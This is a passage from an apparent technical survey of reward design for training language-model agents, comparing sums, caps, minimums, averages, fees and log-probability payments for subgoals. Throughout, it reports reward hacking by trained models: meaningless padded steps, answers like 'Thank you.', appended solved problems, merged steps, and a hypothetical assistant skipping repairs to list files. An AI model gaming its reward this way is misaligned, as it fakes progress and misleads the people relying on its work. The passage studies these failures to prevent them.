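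The rule treats smaller subgoals in the same way. To overrule a claim, a model may have to defeat several other claims that support it, and it can earn partial credit for defeating some of them. A supporting claim counts only if it was justified at the start or if the model changed its status, so the model gets no credit for one that had already failed.

This rule would stop the assistant in the running example from earning a point for a subgoal such as "the program has a name". The assistant could still earn a point for listing files, since it had not listed them at the start. The designer also has to decide what counts as the start. In *Explorer-Zero*, every subtask is already complete when it joins the list, but most were not complete when the episode began. ArgGYM avoids this question because the benchmark sets the goals.

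The rule's effect on a trained agent is unknown. Deveci and colleagues trained a model on ArgGYM but rewarded only complete success in these tasks, where its success rate rose from 24.4 to 80.0 percent. ArgGYM also limits padding more directly, by failing any answer that uses more than twice as many additions as the smallest solution its generator has verified.

### Capping what each step can earn

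The best-known example of padded reasoning comes from *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, by Gao, Xu and colleagues. In 2024 they trained a language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, to solve mathematics problems. It received 5 points for a correct final answer, plus the scores that a process reward model gave to each of its steps. Each step could score at most 1, so six good steps could earn more than the right answer.

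The process reward model had learned from automatically labelled examples. Another model tried to finish each partial solution eight times, and a step was labelled correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. This method can't reliably identify padding, because a model can often still finish the solution when a meaningless step follows a sound beginning.

In one response, the trained model was answering a question about the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The first steps only named things to do, such as finding a pattern and setting up a formula, and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were a single emoji or a word such as "ready" or "nothing". These scored between 0.12 and 0.20, so each still added to the total. The total reward was 146.42, so the response must have contained more than 140 steps.

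Gao and colleagues tried two ways of bounding this total. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score r and replaces any positive result with zero:

Clip reward = min(r − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing and a step that scores below it loses points, so adding steps can never raise the total.

The second method, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

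Delta reward for step k = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

The last step gets no reward from the reward model, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. A step gets more reward when the next one is worse, but when the rewards from step k onwards are added up, everything cancels except rₖ. Training therefore credits each step with its own score and the correctness of the final answer, however many steps follow.

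Delta resembles a net-change reward, but it subtracts in the opposite order and does not fully satisfy Ng and colleagues' condition. Its rewards over a whole response sum to the score of the first step, which the model can still influence. That influence matters little in practice because the first step's score is at most 1, while a correct answer earns 5.

The paper's eight step scores for the padded response show how the rules differ. The table uses a Clip threshold of 0.9 and leaves out the reward for a correct answer.

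| Rule | First five steps only | With the three meaningless steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Clip | 0 | −2.25 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when they added nonsense steps to a correct solution or repeated one of its middle steps. The summed score rose far above the original solution's. Delta kept the total within bounds, and Clip lowered it further as the repetition grew longer.

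They then trained the model under each rule. The next table gives its accuracy on the MATH benchmark, both when it always chose the most likely next word and when it sampled words according to their probabilities.

| Reward used in training | Likeliest words (%) | Sampled words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
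| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The figures for summed scores come from the first of five passes through the training data, and accuracy fell badly in later passes. Clip and Delta prevented this collapse, but they improved much less on training that rewarded only correct answers. Gao and colleagues compared the combined method with answer-only training on six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the models sampled their words, the combined method raised MATH accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. When they always chose the most likely word, it raised accuracy by less than a point on five models and lowered it by 0.4 points on the sixth.

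Clip also works well in the running example, as long as the three repairs stay on the list. With a threshold of 1, a satisfied subgoal scores 0 and an unsatisfied one scores −1. An assistant that attempts all three repairs scores −1.2 on average, and each repair it skips lowers that average by 0.6. Listing files adds nothing to the score, so the assistant has no reason to skip a repair for it.

If only the assistant's own subgoals count, however, it can get the best possible score, 0, by listing one file or by writing no subgoals at all. Even an honest assistant has a reason to leave difficult steps off its list, because a step with a 60 percent chance of success lowers its score by 0.4 points on average. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reward for a correct answer countered this incentive by giving the model a reason to attempt the problem.

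### A fixed list of milestones

The designer can also bound the total by choosing the subgoals in advance. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* for one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A judge model gave partial credit for five specific parts of the solution, and the trained model could not create more. Later parts were worth much more than earlier ones.

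Before training, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9 percent of attempts. Training with a reward only for the right answer raised this to 10.2 percent, while training with the milestones raised it to 92.2 percent. Rewards for subgoals can therefore help a lot when the agent seldom reaches the final goal by itself, so designers try to repair them instead of removing them.

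A fixed list can still reward an agent that never finishes. Clay and colleagues also started from a version of the model that they had trained to avoid the correct solution. It never solved the problem under either reward, but with the milestones its average reward rose steadily to about 0.6 as it learned to collect partial credit. The experiment also covered only one problem, whose solution the researchers knew. Reliable milestones would be much harder to write for a task that nobody has solved.

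### Scoring by the weakest step

A chain of reasoning is usually only as good as its worst step. Researchers often use this fact when they choose between finished answers: they score every step and pick the answer whose lowest score is highest. Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to training in PURE, the method they propose in *Stop Summation*. Its objective is the expected value of

min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

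where r₁ to rₙ are the scores of a response's n steps. For the padded response above, the minimum is 0.93 for the first five steps and 0.12 once the meaningless steps are included.

PURE also changes how training assigns credit within a response. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w receives that score as its return, and every later step receives 0. The earlier steps share this return because they led to step w, while the later steps had no effect on the minimum. In the nine-step response described earlier, training on the sum had made the preliminary thinking more likely. Training on the minimum made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

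Cheng and colleagues don't compute the minimum directly. They multiply each score by a weight and add up the results, so that existing training code needs little change:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

T controls how much weight the lowest score gets. As T approaches 0, the lowest score gets all the weight and the result becomes the exact minimum. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1.

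This approximation lets padding raise the score slightly, because easy steps take some of the weight away from the worst one. Suppose a response has one bad step that scores 0.20. Adding a hundred steps that score 0.98 raises the result to about 0.23, and adding a thousand raises it to about 0.43. Responses in these experiments were limited to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), which restricts how much padding a model could add.

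### What happened when PURE replaced the sum

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One version of the training used rewards only from a process reward model, and another used rewards only from checking final answers. A mixed version used the process reward model on every problem and also checked the answers to a tenth of them.

Under the sum, training collapsed by step 25, even in the mixed version. By step 80, the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged around 30 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 percent before training. Under the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved versions of the model scored 49.3 percent with the process reward alone and 53.3 percent with the mixture, compared with 48.3 percent when the reward came only from final answers. On one benchmark, training with step scores reached the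 same accuracy in about 30 percent as many training steps.

The mixture's lead is less convincing than it looks from the averages, because most of it comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixture scored 82.5 percent and the other two methods scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods averaged between 45.3 and 46.0 percent. The difference between the minimum and the sum is much larger and doesn't depend on a single benchmark.

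Using the minimum step reward didn't end reward hacking. With the process reward alone, accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward kept rising, in one case at training step 270. The model had learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on the process reward model. They attribute it to the reward model scoring each step using only the question and the text so far, which means it can't detect that no solution will follow. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented the failure in their main experiment.

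In another version, the language model wrote its whole solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines that the reward model used to detect the end of a step. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the baseline, an amount that training subtracts from each reward to compare a response with others to the same question. They had subtracted the average step reward once for every step, which penalised writing more steps. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps removed this bias.

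These explanations are convincing, but scoring by the minimum also helps explain why the answers became shorter. If a reward model gives "Thank you." a high score, an agent scored on the sum would gain by writing it many times. An agent scored on the minimum needs to write it only once, and adding a real solution can only lower the score.

Repetition can still cause trouble, because repeating a good step leaves the minimum unchanged. In another experiment with the mixed reward, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward. Long, repetitive responses began to pass the final-answer check at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Treating highly repetitive responses as wrong did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

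### Why a minimum favours short lists

Adding a subgoal to the list can lower the minimum score or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. If the current minimum is m and the new subgoal scores r, the new minimum is the smaller of m and r. Unfortunately, for the same reason, removing a subgoal can never lower the minimum, and removing the lowest-scoring one usually raises it.

In the running example, the minimum is 1 if the assistant satisfies everything on the list and 0 otherwise. With the three repairs on the list, the expected score is 0.216, the chance that all three succeed. File listings always succeed, so adding them in the spare hour doesn't change the expected score. The table compares a list that must include all three repairs with one that includes only what the assistant chooses to attempt.

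| What the assistant does | Expected score if the repairs must stay on the list | Expected score if it chooses the list |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts three repairs | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Attempts three repairs and lists ten files | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Attempts two repairs and lists 110 files | 0 | 0.36 |
| Lists one file | 0 | 1 |

When the list must include the repairs, taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad and heavily penalizes crowding out. The assistant also gains nothing by splitting a repair into parts and doing only the easy ones, because a missing part makes the minimum 0. But when the assistant chooses the list, it scores best with a list that has one file listing and no repairs. Like the fixed repairs, PURE's checks on final answers made the model's reward depend on something it could not leave out.

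Even with a fixed list, the minimum suits some kinds of work better than others. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so it makes sense for that step to decide the score. The three repairs are more independent, and each one helps the user. If the first repair fails, the minimum is already 0 and the assistant has no incentive to attempt the other two. An assistant that stops at its first failure fixes 1.176 faults on average, compared with 1.8 for one that always attempts all three.

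## Dividing by the number of subgoals

The designer can divide the sum by the number of subgoals, so the score is the share of subgoals that the agent satisfied and cannot exceed 1 however long the list grows. This average is more forgiving than the minimum, which lets one failure cancel the credit for everything else. It is the simpler of two kinds of normalisation. The other gives the subgoals fixed weights that add up to 1.

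Researchers already use averages for this purpose. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns a process reward model from expert solutions, averages the step rewards instead of adding them when it trains that model, to reduce reward hacking. Kimi K2.5's bonus for the rate at which sub-agents finish their subtasks is also an average. But an average only limits how much an agent can gain from padding and doesn't eliminate the gain.

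### When another subgoal raises the average

Suppose the list has n subgoals and the expected average is A, so the agent expects to satisfy nA of them. It now adds a subgoal that succeeds with probability p, without affecting the others. The new expected average is (nA + p)/(n + 1), and the change is

(nA + p)/(n + 1) − A = (p − A)/(n + 1)

Since n + 1 is positive, the average rises exactly when p is greater than A, so adding a subgoal that is certain to succeed raises any average below 1. Removing a subgoal whose p is below A also raises the average, by (A − p)/(n − 1). An agent scored this way has a reason to add easy subgoals and leave out hard ones.

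The average also equals 1 minus the fraction of subgoals that the agent fails. Adding easy subgoals leaves the number of failures unchanged but lowers this fraction by making the list longer. Each added subgoal raises the score less than the one before, and the score approaches 1 without reaching it.

The table applies this to the running example, assuming that the three repairs stay on the list even if the assistant ignores them.

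| Repairs attempted | File listings | Expected average | Faults fixed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.600 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.908 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 110 | 0.984 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 210 | 0.989 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 310 | 0.990 | 0 |

The assistant still scores best by abandoning every repair. If it can also remove the repairs from the list, it doesn't need 310 file listings, because a list containing only one file listing scores a perfect 1.

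Dividing does let a much smaller reward for the outcome outweigh the padding. Under the plain sum, the designer needed a bonus of more than 166 points for each fixed fault. Under the average, about 0.13 is enough. A bonus of 0.67 is enough even if the assistant finds a way to list files a thousand times faster, because dropping a repair means 0.6 fewer fixed faults on average and can raise the average score by at most 0.4. The bonus needed still depends on how hard the repairs are. If each one succeeded with probability 0.1, the designer would need a bonus of up to 9, compared with 999 under the sum.

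### Recommendations that grew under an average

Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) in effect tested the average rule in *ProRL*. They trained a small model to recommend a path of up to ten items leading a user from their current tastes towards a target, for instance from science fiction films to a comedy. A simulator built from real viewing and buying histories estimated the probability that the user would accept each item. In one experiment, the only reward was the average of these probabilities over the path.

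The paths grew to the ten-item maximum within a few hundred training updates, even though adding items does not by itself raise an average, and the model gave nearly the same path to every user. Hou and colleagues measured how much each new item changed the reward and found that the change was positive on average at every position. When the reward is an average, that change equals (p − A)/(n + 1), as derived above, so the later items must usually have been more acceptable than the path before them. One possible reason is that the simulator treats earlier recommendations as part of the user's history, which could make similar items look more acceptable.

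Hou and colleagues accept that the best paths may be long, but they object to the order in which the model learns. Early in training, its attempts differ more in length than in quality, so it learns to keep going before it learns what to recommend. They prove this for a simplified model that stops with the same probability after every item. If each further item brings at least some fixed positive reward on average, training pushes the probability of stopping towards zero.

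Their remedy is to subtract the average step reward from every step, so that a typical extra item adds nothing to the total. They estimate this average from the model's own attempts during the first pass through the training data. Path lengths then settled between three and four items. Choosing the amount to subtract by hand worked badly, at least for a reward based on the user's interest in the target. With no subtraction, the paths had ten items. With 0.6 their length kept changing, with 0.8 they had about one item, and with 1.0 they were almost empty.

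The subtraction alone was not enough, however. Hou and colleagues also combined it with GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, and the paths stayed at ten items throughout. The lengths became moderate when training compared rewards from each position onwards instead of giving every step credit for the whole path.

### Two step averages that failed in opposite directions

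The effect of division is clearer in reasoning models, because *SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025; also known as *ScalePRM*) tested it in two ways. It trained a model on mathematics with several rewards based on judgments of individual steps.

They first built the success test. One language model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and another judged every solution 16 times without seeing the right answer. A majority vote determined whether each step was labeled correct. They used about 63,000 of these examples to train a process reward model that writes an analysis of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution.

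The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first learned to imitate 113,000 worked solutions with clearly marked steps. It then trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems, making 16 attempts at each. GRPO turned each attempt's reward r into a training signal, (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

One of the rewards mixed the share of correct steps with the verdict:

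0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number marked correct, and y is 1 if the reward model accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. During training, the reward and the number of steps rose together. Final accuracy was lower with this reward than with any other that Rahman and colleagues compared.

The paper prints two solutions to the same problem about number bases, one with 19 steps from early in training and one with 39 steps from later. Both reach the right answer, 70. The later one takes nine steps to convert two numbers to base 10, while the earlier one took two. The later solution also mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then discards it. One wrong step lowers the step average by about 5 percent in a 19-step solution, but by less than 3 percent in a 39-step solution.

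The growth follows from the formula. With e wrong steps, k/n equals 1 − e/n, so the model raises its score by splitting correct arithmetic into more steps. Two wrong steps give an average of 0.895 in a 19-step solution and 0.949 in a 39-step one. Multiplying by 0.4 reduces the difference to about 0.02, which looks trivial beside the 0.6 for the verdict.

GRPO makes this difference matter much more than it seems to. If all 16 attempts at a problem receive the same verdict, subtracting μ removes the verdict and dividing by σ cancels the factor of 0.4. Each attempt's advantage then depends only on how its share of correct steps compares with the others', however small the differences are. This happens most often on problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A bounded reward can therefore affect training as much as a large one.

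The other reward came from *RL Tango* (2025), which alternates between training a problem-solver and a verifier. In a solution with K steps, each step earns 1/K if correct and −1/K if incorrect. Rahman and colleagues weighted this reward at 20 percent of the training signal and the verdict at 80 percent. The model began putting its whole solution into a single step.

Their explanation is that one correct step earns 1/1, whereas several steps dilute the reward. That can't be all of it, because K correct steps earning 1/K each also add up to 1. The rest comes from the training rule, which subtracts the average step reward, μ, from every step and then adds up the results from each step onwards. In a solution with no errors, the first step is therefore credited with

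(1 − Kμ)/σ

If most steps in the group are correct, μ is positive and each further step lowers the solution's score. Suppose μ is 0.08. Before dividing by σ, a solution with one step scores 0.92, one with ten steps scores 0.2, and one with twenty scores −0.6. Cheng and colleagues had traced PURE's single-step answers to a similar subtraction.

Two other features of the training favoured solutions written as a single step. Each step is credited only with its own reward and those after it, so even before the subtraction, the average step in a correct ten-step solution receives 55 percent of the total, while a single step receives all of it. The reward model also tended to score a one-step solution on its first part, so it could miss later errors.

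Both rewards divide by the number of steps, but they create opposite incentives. The share k/n is a single score for the whole solution, so adding correct steps dilutes its errors. The other reward subtracts a common average from each step's score, so that average is subtracted again for every step a solution adds.

Rahman and colleagues added penalties to control the number of steps but don't give a formula for them. In their main comparison, which appears to include these penalties, training with the reward from *RL Tango* gave an average accuracy of 41.2 percent on three benchmarks. Rewarding only the verdict gave 41.1 percent, so the step rewards added almost nothing. Training against known correct answers gave 38 percent.

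The best result, 44.0 percent, came from a method that doesn't average the steps. It starts with the training signal from the verdict and cancels it at any step where the judgment of that step disagrees with the verdict, so that a correct step in a failed solution isn't discouraged. But this method also needed a penalty, because without one, solutions kept getting longer and the reward model found few of the errors in them.

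Rewarding only the verdict removes any direct gain from adding or merging steps. However, the model exploited this reward by appending problems it had already solved. Its training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while its accuracy on one benchmark fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

### Padding with obvious facts

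The average rule also applies to a common way of measuring whether a language model tells the truth. FActScore and similar tools break a text into short claims and report its factual precision, the share of claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. If a text makes ten claims and five are supported, adding fifteen obvious truths raises its precision from 50 to 80 percent, even though the five unsupported claims remain.

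In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Mistral-7B to write uninformative biographies, and its precision rose from 54.0 to 83.0 percent. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2 percent after the same training. A version of Mistral-7B that learned to repeat easy facts in different words reached 78.0 percent.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended sentences from the uninformative model. With enough of these sentences, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals. The experiments show that the measure is easy to exploit, but not that a model trained on it will learn to exploit it on its own, because the researchers taught the models what to write.

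Their repair selects which claims to count. It discards claims that follow from a list of near-certainties, such as that the subject is a person or exists, and it never keeps two claims if one implies the other. Among the rest it prefers the more surprising ones, giving each claim c the weight

−log P(c | H)

where H is the list of near-certainties. The uninformative biographies from Mistral-7B then scored 36.2 percent and those from GPT-2 scored 0.7 percent, while ordinary biographies fell only from 54.0 to 49.6. The filter also stops a model from collecting half marks by listing every possibility. If a text claims that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, one of the two must be true, but Jiang and colleagues keep only the combined claim, which is false.

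In practice, models trained on factual precision have tended to shorten their answers rather than pad them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) reports that the model's answers became much shorter and less detailed. An answer with one correct fact has the same precision as an answer with fifty, and it is far easier to get right. The model raised its average by leaving out the claims it was less sure of.

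Rewarding detail as well brings padding back. In an early experiment, a model had to say who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues settled on a reward with three parts:

F/(T + 1) + a log(1 + F) + bJ

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, and a and b are weights. Adding 1 to T already helps longer answers a little, because one true claim scores 0.5 and fifty score 0.98. The logarithm adds less reward for each further fact, but it always adds some, so the judge term is needed to prevent irrelevant ones.

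Training with all three parts raised precision by an average of 23.1 points across six benchmarks. The answers also contained 23 percent more supported facts, and a judge model preferred them to the original model's answers more than half the time.

Averaging works much better when subgoals added as padding fail the success test. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model that answers chemistry questions by calling software tools. When its reward was the share of necessary calls it made, it made 18.33 calls per question, although the reference solutions needed only 3.15. About half were repeats, and in 97 percent of attempts it ran out of calls before giving an answer. After the researchers added a precision term, the share of the model's calls that appear in the reference solution, the model made about three calls per question and always finished.

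Under that precision term, an unnecessary call cannot succeed, so it can only lower the average. The designer needs a reference list that the agent cannot change. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a related approach to factual answers, with a checklist of facts prepared before training and a penalty for excessive length.

### Reserving most of the weight for assigned subgoals

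A designer can let the agent write subgoals and still limit their value by giving them a fixed share of the total weight. Suppose the three repairs hold 90 percent of the weight, or 0.3 each, and everything the assistant creates shares the remaining 10 percent. Attempting all three repairs earns 0.54 on average, and a single file listing in the spare hour earns another 0.10, for a total of 0.64. An assistant that only lists files earns 0.10, whether it completes one listing or 310.

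This removes crowding out in the running example. If the assistant had 30 hours instead of 31, though, it would have to skip a repair to list even one file, and crowding out could return. If the assigned subgoals hold a share W of the weight, skipping a repair loses 0.2W and listing a file gains 1 − W, so the assistant keeps all three repairs only if W is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. If each repair succeeded with probability 0.1, W would have to exceed about 97%. The right division of weight therefore depends on how hard the assigned work is, but not on how fast the assistant can list files, since a single listing earns all the weight given to created subgoals.

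The first reward in *SPARK* is a scheme of this kind. It gives 60 percent for the result and splits the other 40 percent equally among the steps that the model writes. Capping the steps' share did not stop the model from inflating them. When every attempt received the same verdict on its result, training compared the attempts only on the steps' share, which the model could inflate.

A model can also pad its answers when the whole list is fixed in advance. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards based on a rubric, a weighted checklist like the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The reward is the weighted share of the rubric's points that an answer covers. The model can't add points to the rubric, but it has the same incentive as the critique-writing model to write too much. On medical questions, a model trained this way gave longer answers with more unnecessary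 and false content. Its answers won only 10.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained model's answers.

Their fix gives each point in the rubric one unit of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address that point, so four sentences covering the same point get a quarter each. A sentence that addresses several points gets credit from each. A grader model then sets a threshold for the answer, and any sentence with less credit than that counts as unnecessary.

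An answer's precision is the share of its sentences that are both necessary and true. Ryu and colleagues combine precision with coverage in a weighted harmonic mean, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. Adding obvious truths no longer helps, because a true sentence that addresses nothing in the rubric counts as a failure. The win rate on medical questions rose from 10.6 to 68.0 percent, while coverage stayed about the same. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the win rate rose from 22.1 to 74.1 percent.

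### Sharing a weight among the parts

Dividing credit in this way suggests how to stop an agent from raising its score by splitting subgoals. When the agent splits a subgoal, the parts can share the original's weight. If it splits a subgoal worth 1 into ten parts, the parts are still worth 1 in total. Splitting one of the parts again doesn't change the total either, because the smaller parts share only that part's weight.

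Although the maximum stays the same, the expected score can still rise. Let the parts have shares v₁, v₂, …, vₘ that add up to 1, and success probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ. The parent succeeds only if every part does, so its probability of success, P, cannot be greater than that of any part. It follows that

v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₘpₘ ≥ P

Splitting therefore never lowers the expected score, and raises it whenever a part with some weight can succeed while another fails. Some of that gain is the partial credit that makes subgoals useful in training. Splitting becomes a problem when the agent chooses the parts, because it also decides how much of the weight goes to easy ones.

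Suppose the three repairs now share all of the weight, and the assistant splits each into nine trivial parts and one hard part, the repair itself. If every part has equal weight, the trivial parts carry 90 percent of the total. At six minutes each, the assistant can complete all 27 in 2.7 hours and earn 0.90 without fixing anything, while attempting the three unsplit repairs would earn 0.60 on average. It has time left to attempt two repairs, but each ten-hour attempt adds only 0.02 to its expected score. With 99 trivial parts for each hard one, an attempt would add only 0.002.

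Crowding out also returns. An assistant that attempts all three repairs has time for only ten trivial parts and scores about 0.39, while one that completes the trivial parts first and then attempts two repairs scores 0.94. The designer could withhold the parent's weight until every part is complete, but then the assistant would get no partial credit. To keep partial credit, the designer has to give the hard part a larger share than the trivial ones, which requires estimating how hard each part is.

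## Charging for new subgoals and paying by difficulty

A designer who can't judge how hard each part is could charge the same amount for every subgoal the agent adds. A creation fee is a fixed amount, f, that the agent loses for each created subgoal, whether or not it goes on to satisfy it. Assigned subgoals stay free. If a created subgoal has weight w and succeeds with probability p, adding it changes the expected score by

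pw − f

so it is worth adding whenever pw is greater than f. Critical-level views in population ethics make a similar subtraction for each person added to the world.

When all weights are equal and the fee rises, the subgoals least likely to succeed stop being worth creating first, and those certain to succeed stop last. This is the wrong order for stopping padding. Suppose the assistant in the running example could also add a useful subgoal with a 0.3 chance of success, such as writing a test that reproduces an intermittent fault. The table shows what each kind of created subgoal earns on average after the fee, with every weight set to 1.

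| Fee | File listing (certain) | Step with a 0.6 chance | Useful test with a 0.3 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

With a fee of 0.5, the assistant no longer adds the useful test but still earns five points an hour by listing files. It skips every repair and scores 155, compared with 310 without a fee. Listings stop crowding out repairs only when the fee passes 0.994, because the 100 listings that fit in the time of one repair then earn less than the repair's 0.6 points. The assistant stops padding its score in the spare hour when the fee reaches 1, the full weight of a subgoal.

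At that point no created subgoal can earn anything directly, since p cannot exceed 1. Creating one could still help the assistant indirectly by making the repairs more likely to succeed. If the test raised a repair's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9, it would add 0.3 points, but the assistant would lose 0.7 on the test itself. The assistant would score higher by writing the test without putting it on the list. The fee then works much like a rule that scores only assigned subgoals, and the designer loses both the partial credit and a record of the agent's plan.

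A deposit that the agent gets back when it succeeds deters only hard subgoals, because the agent loses nothing on an easy one such as a file listing. A fee that rises with each new subgoal works better. If the fee is 0.1 points for the first created subgoal, 0.2 for the second and so on, the assistant gains from nine listings, which fit in the spare hour, so it has no reason to skip a repair. But the fee for then adding the useful test would be a full point.

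Any penalty per new subgoal also encourages the agent to merge subgoals, as the model trained with PURE did when it wrote whole solutions as a single step. Hou and colleagues in effect used such a penalty too when they subtracted an amount for each recommended item, and the paths were left almost empty when they set that amount too high.

### Paying more for unlikely successes

Instead of charging every subgoal the same, the designer can pay more for the ones that are less likely to succeed. One natural choice is to pay −log p for a success and nothing for a failure. This is the weight that Jiang and colleagues gave to surprising claims in their repair of factual precision. A certain success earns nothing, because log 1 is 0. The expected reward is

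−p log p

and its slope is −log p − 1, which is zero when p = 1/e, or about 0.37. The expected reward is highest there and falls towards zero on both sides.

| Chance of success | Reward for succeeding | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 |

The agent's incentives depend on the exact reward formula. If the designer gave a reward of 1/p for completing a subgoal with success probability p, every subgoal would have an expected reward of 1, including the certain ones, and the agent could again raise its score by adding easy subgoals. If the reward were (1 − p)/p, the expected reward would be 1 − p, and the agent would do best with tasks that it almost never completes.

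The logarithm also deals neatly with splitting. If a subgoal needs two steps, with chances p₁ and then p₂, the chance of completing both is p₁p₂, and

−log(p₁p₂) = −log p₁ − log p₂

An agent that completes everything therefore earns the same total no matter how finely it splits the work. An agent that completes the first step but fails the second still earns partial credit, but only if success at the first step was uncertain. The nine trivial parts, which made up 90 percent of the score under equal weights, now add nothing to it.

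In the running example, the file listings become worthless and the assistant attempts all three repairs, for an expected score of 0.92. But a subgoal can be uncertain without being useful. The assistant could add "call this coin toss correctly", which takes six minutes and succeeds half the time. Each toss earns 0.35 points on average, so 310 of them earn about 107. The assistant again skips every repair, because the rule rewards uncertainty rather than the particular kind of difficulty the designer wanted.

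The rule also needs a value for p. A designer could ask a person or another model to estimate it, but the easiest method is to let an agent attempt the task several times and count the successes.

### Proposer rewards in self-play

Self-play training uses this method on a large scale. The proposer's reward usually depends on the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model in both roles. The proposer writes short Python programs, and the solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python itself checks the answers. The proposer's reward is

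1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Trained this way without human-written problems, a 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

The formula seems to favour tasks that are almost impossible, but a proposer that aims too high will often see every attempt fail. If the true chance of success is p and the solver makes n attempts, the expected reward is

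(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term is the chance that all n attempts fail. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest when p is about 0.26.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts this reward to software repair. The proposer breaks a real program by deleting code or reversing past changes, then weakens the program's tests to hide the fault. The solver sees the missing tests and must make them pass. The proposer gets −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks, −0.8 if the solve rate s is 0 or 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise. For valid bugs, this is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so it is highest at the same solve rate. With eight solver attempts per bug, Wei and colleagues put the best target solve rate at around 0.2. Their model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark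 of real software issues, and did better than a version trained on human-written issues.

Absolute Zero and the software system both rely on running code to check answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a method for questions that no program can check. They trained separate proposer and solver models on mathematics, and took the solver's most common answer as correct. If a is the share of its ten answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward before penalties is

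1 − 2|a − ½|

The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do. Huang and colleagues set the peak at one half because the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, p(1 − p), is highest there, and earlier theory links that variance to how much a solver can learn from a task. To discourage repetition, they group similar questions in each batch and subtract a penalty equal to the group's share of the batch. If a fifth of the questions are similar, each of those loses 0.2.

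*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. For arithmetic and algebra, the proposer gets a reward of 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 otherwise. For programming, the proposer writes five tests along with the problem and gets 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. The reward doesn't distinguish between a task the solver nearly always gets right and one it rarely gets right.

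| System | Proposer's main reward | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − s, or 0 at the extremes | True solve rate near 0.26, with eight attempts |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 1 − 1.8s, or −0.8 at the extremes | The same |
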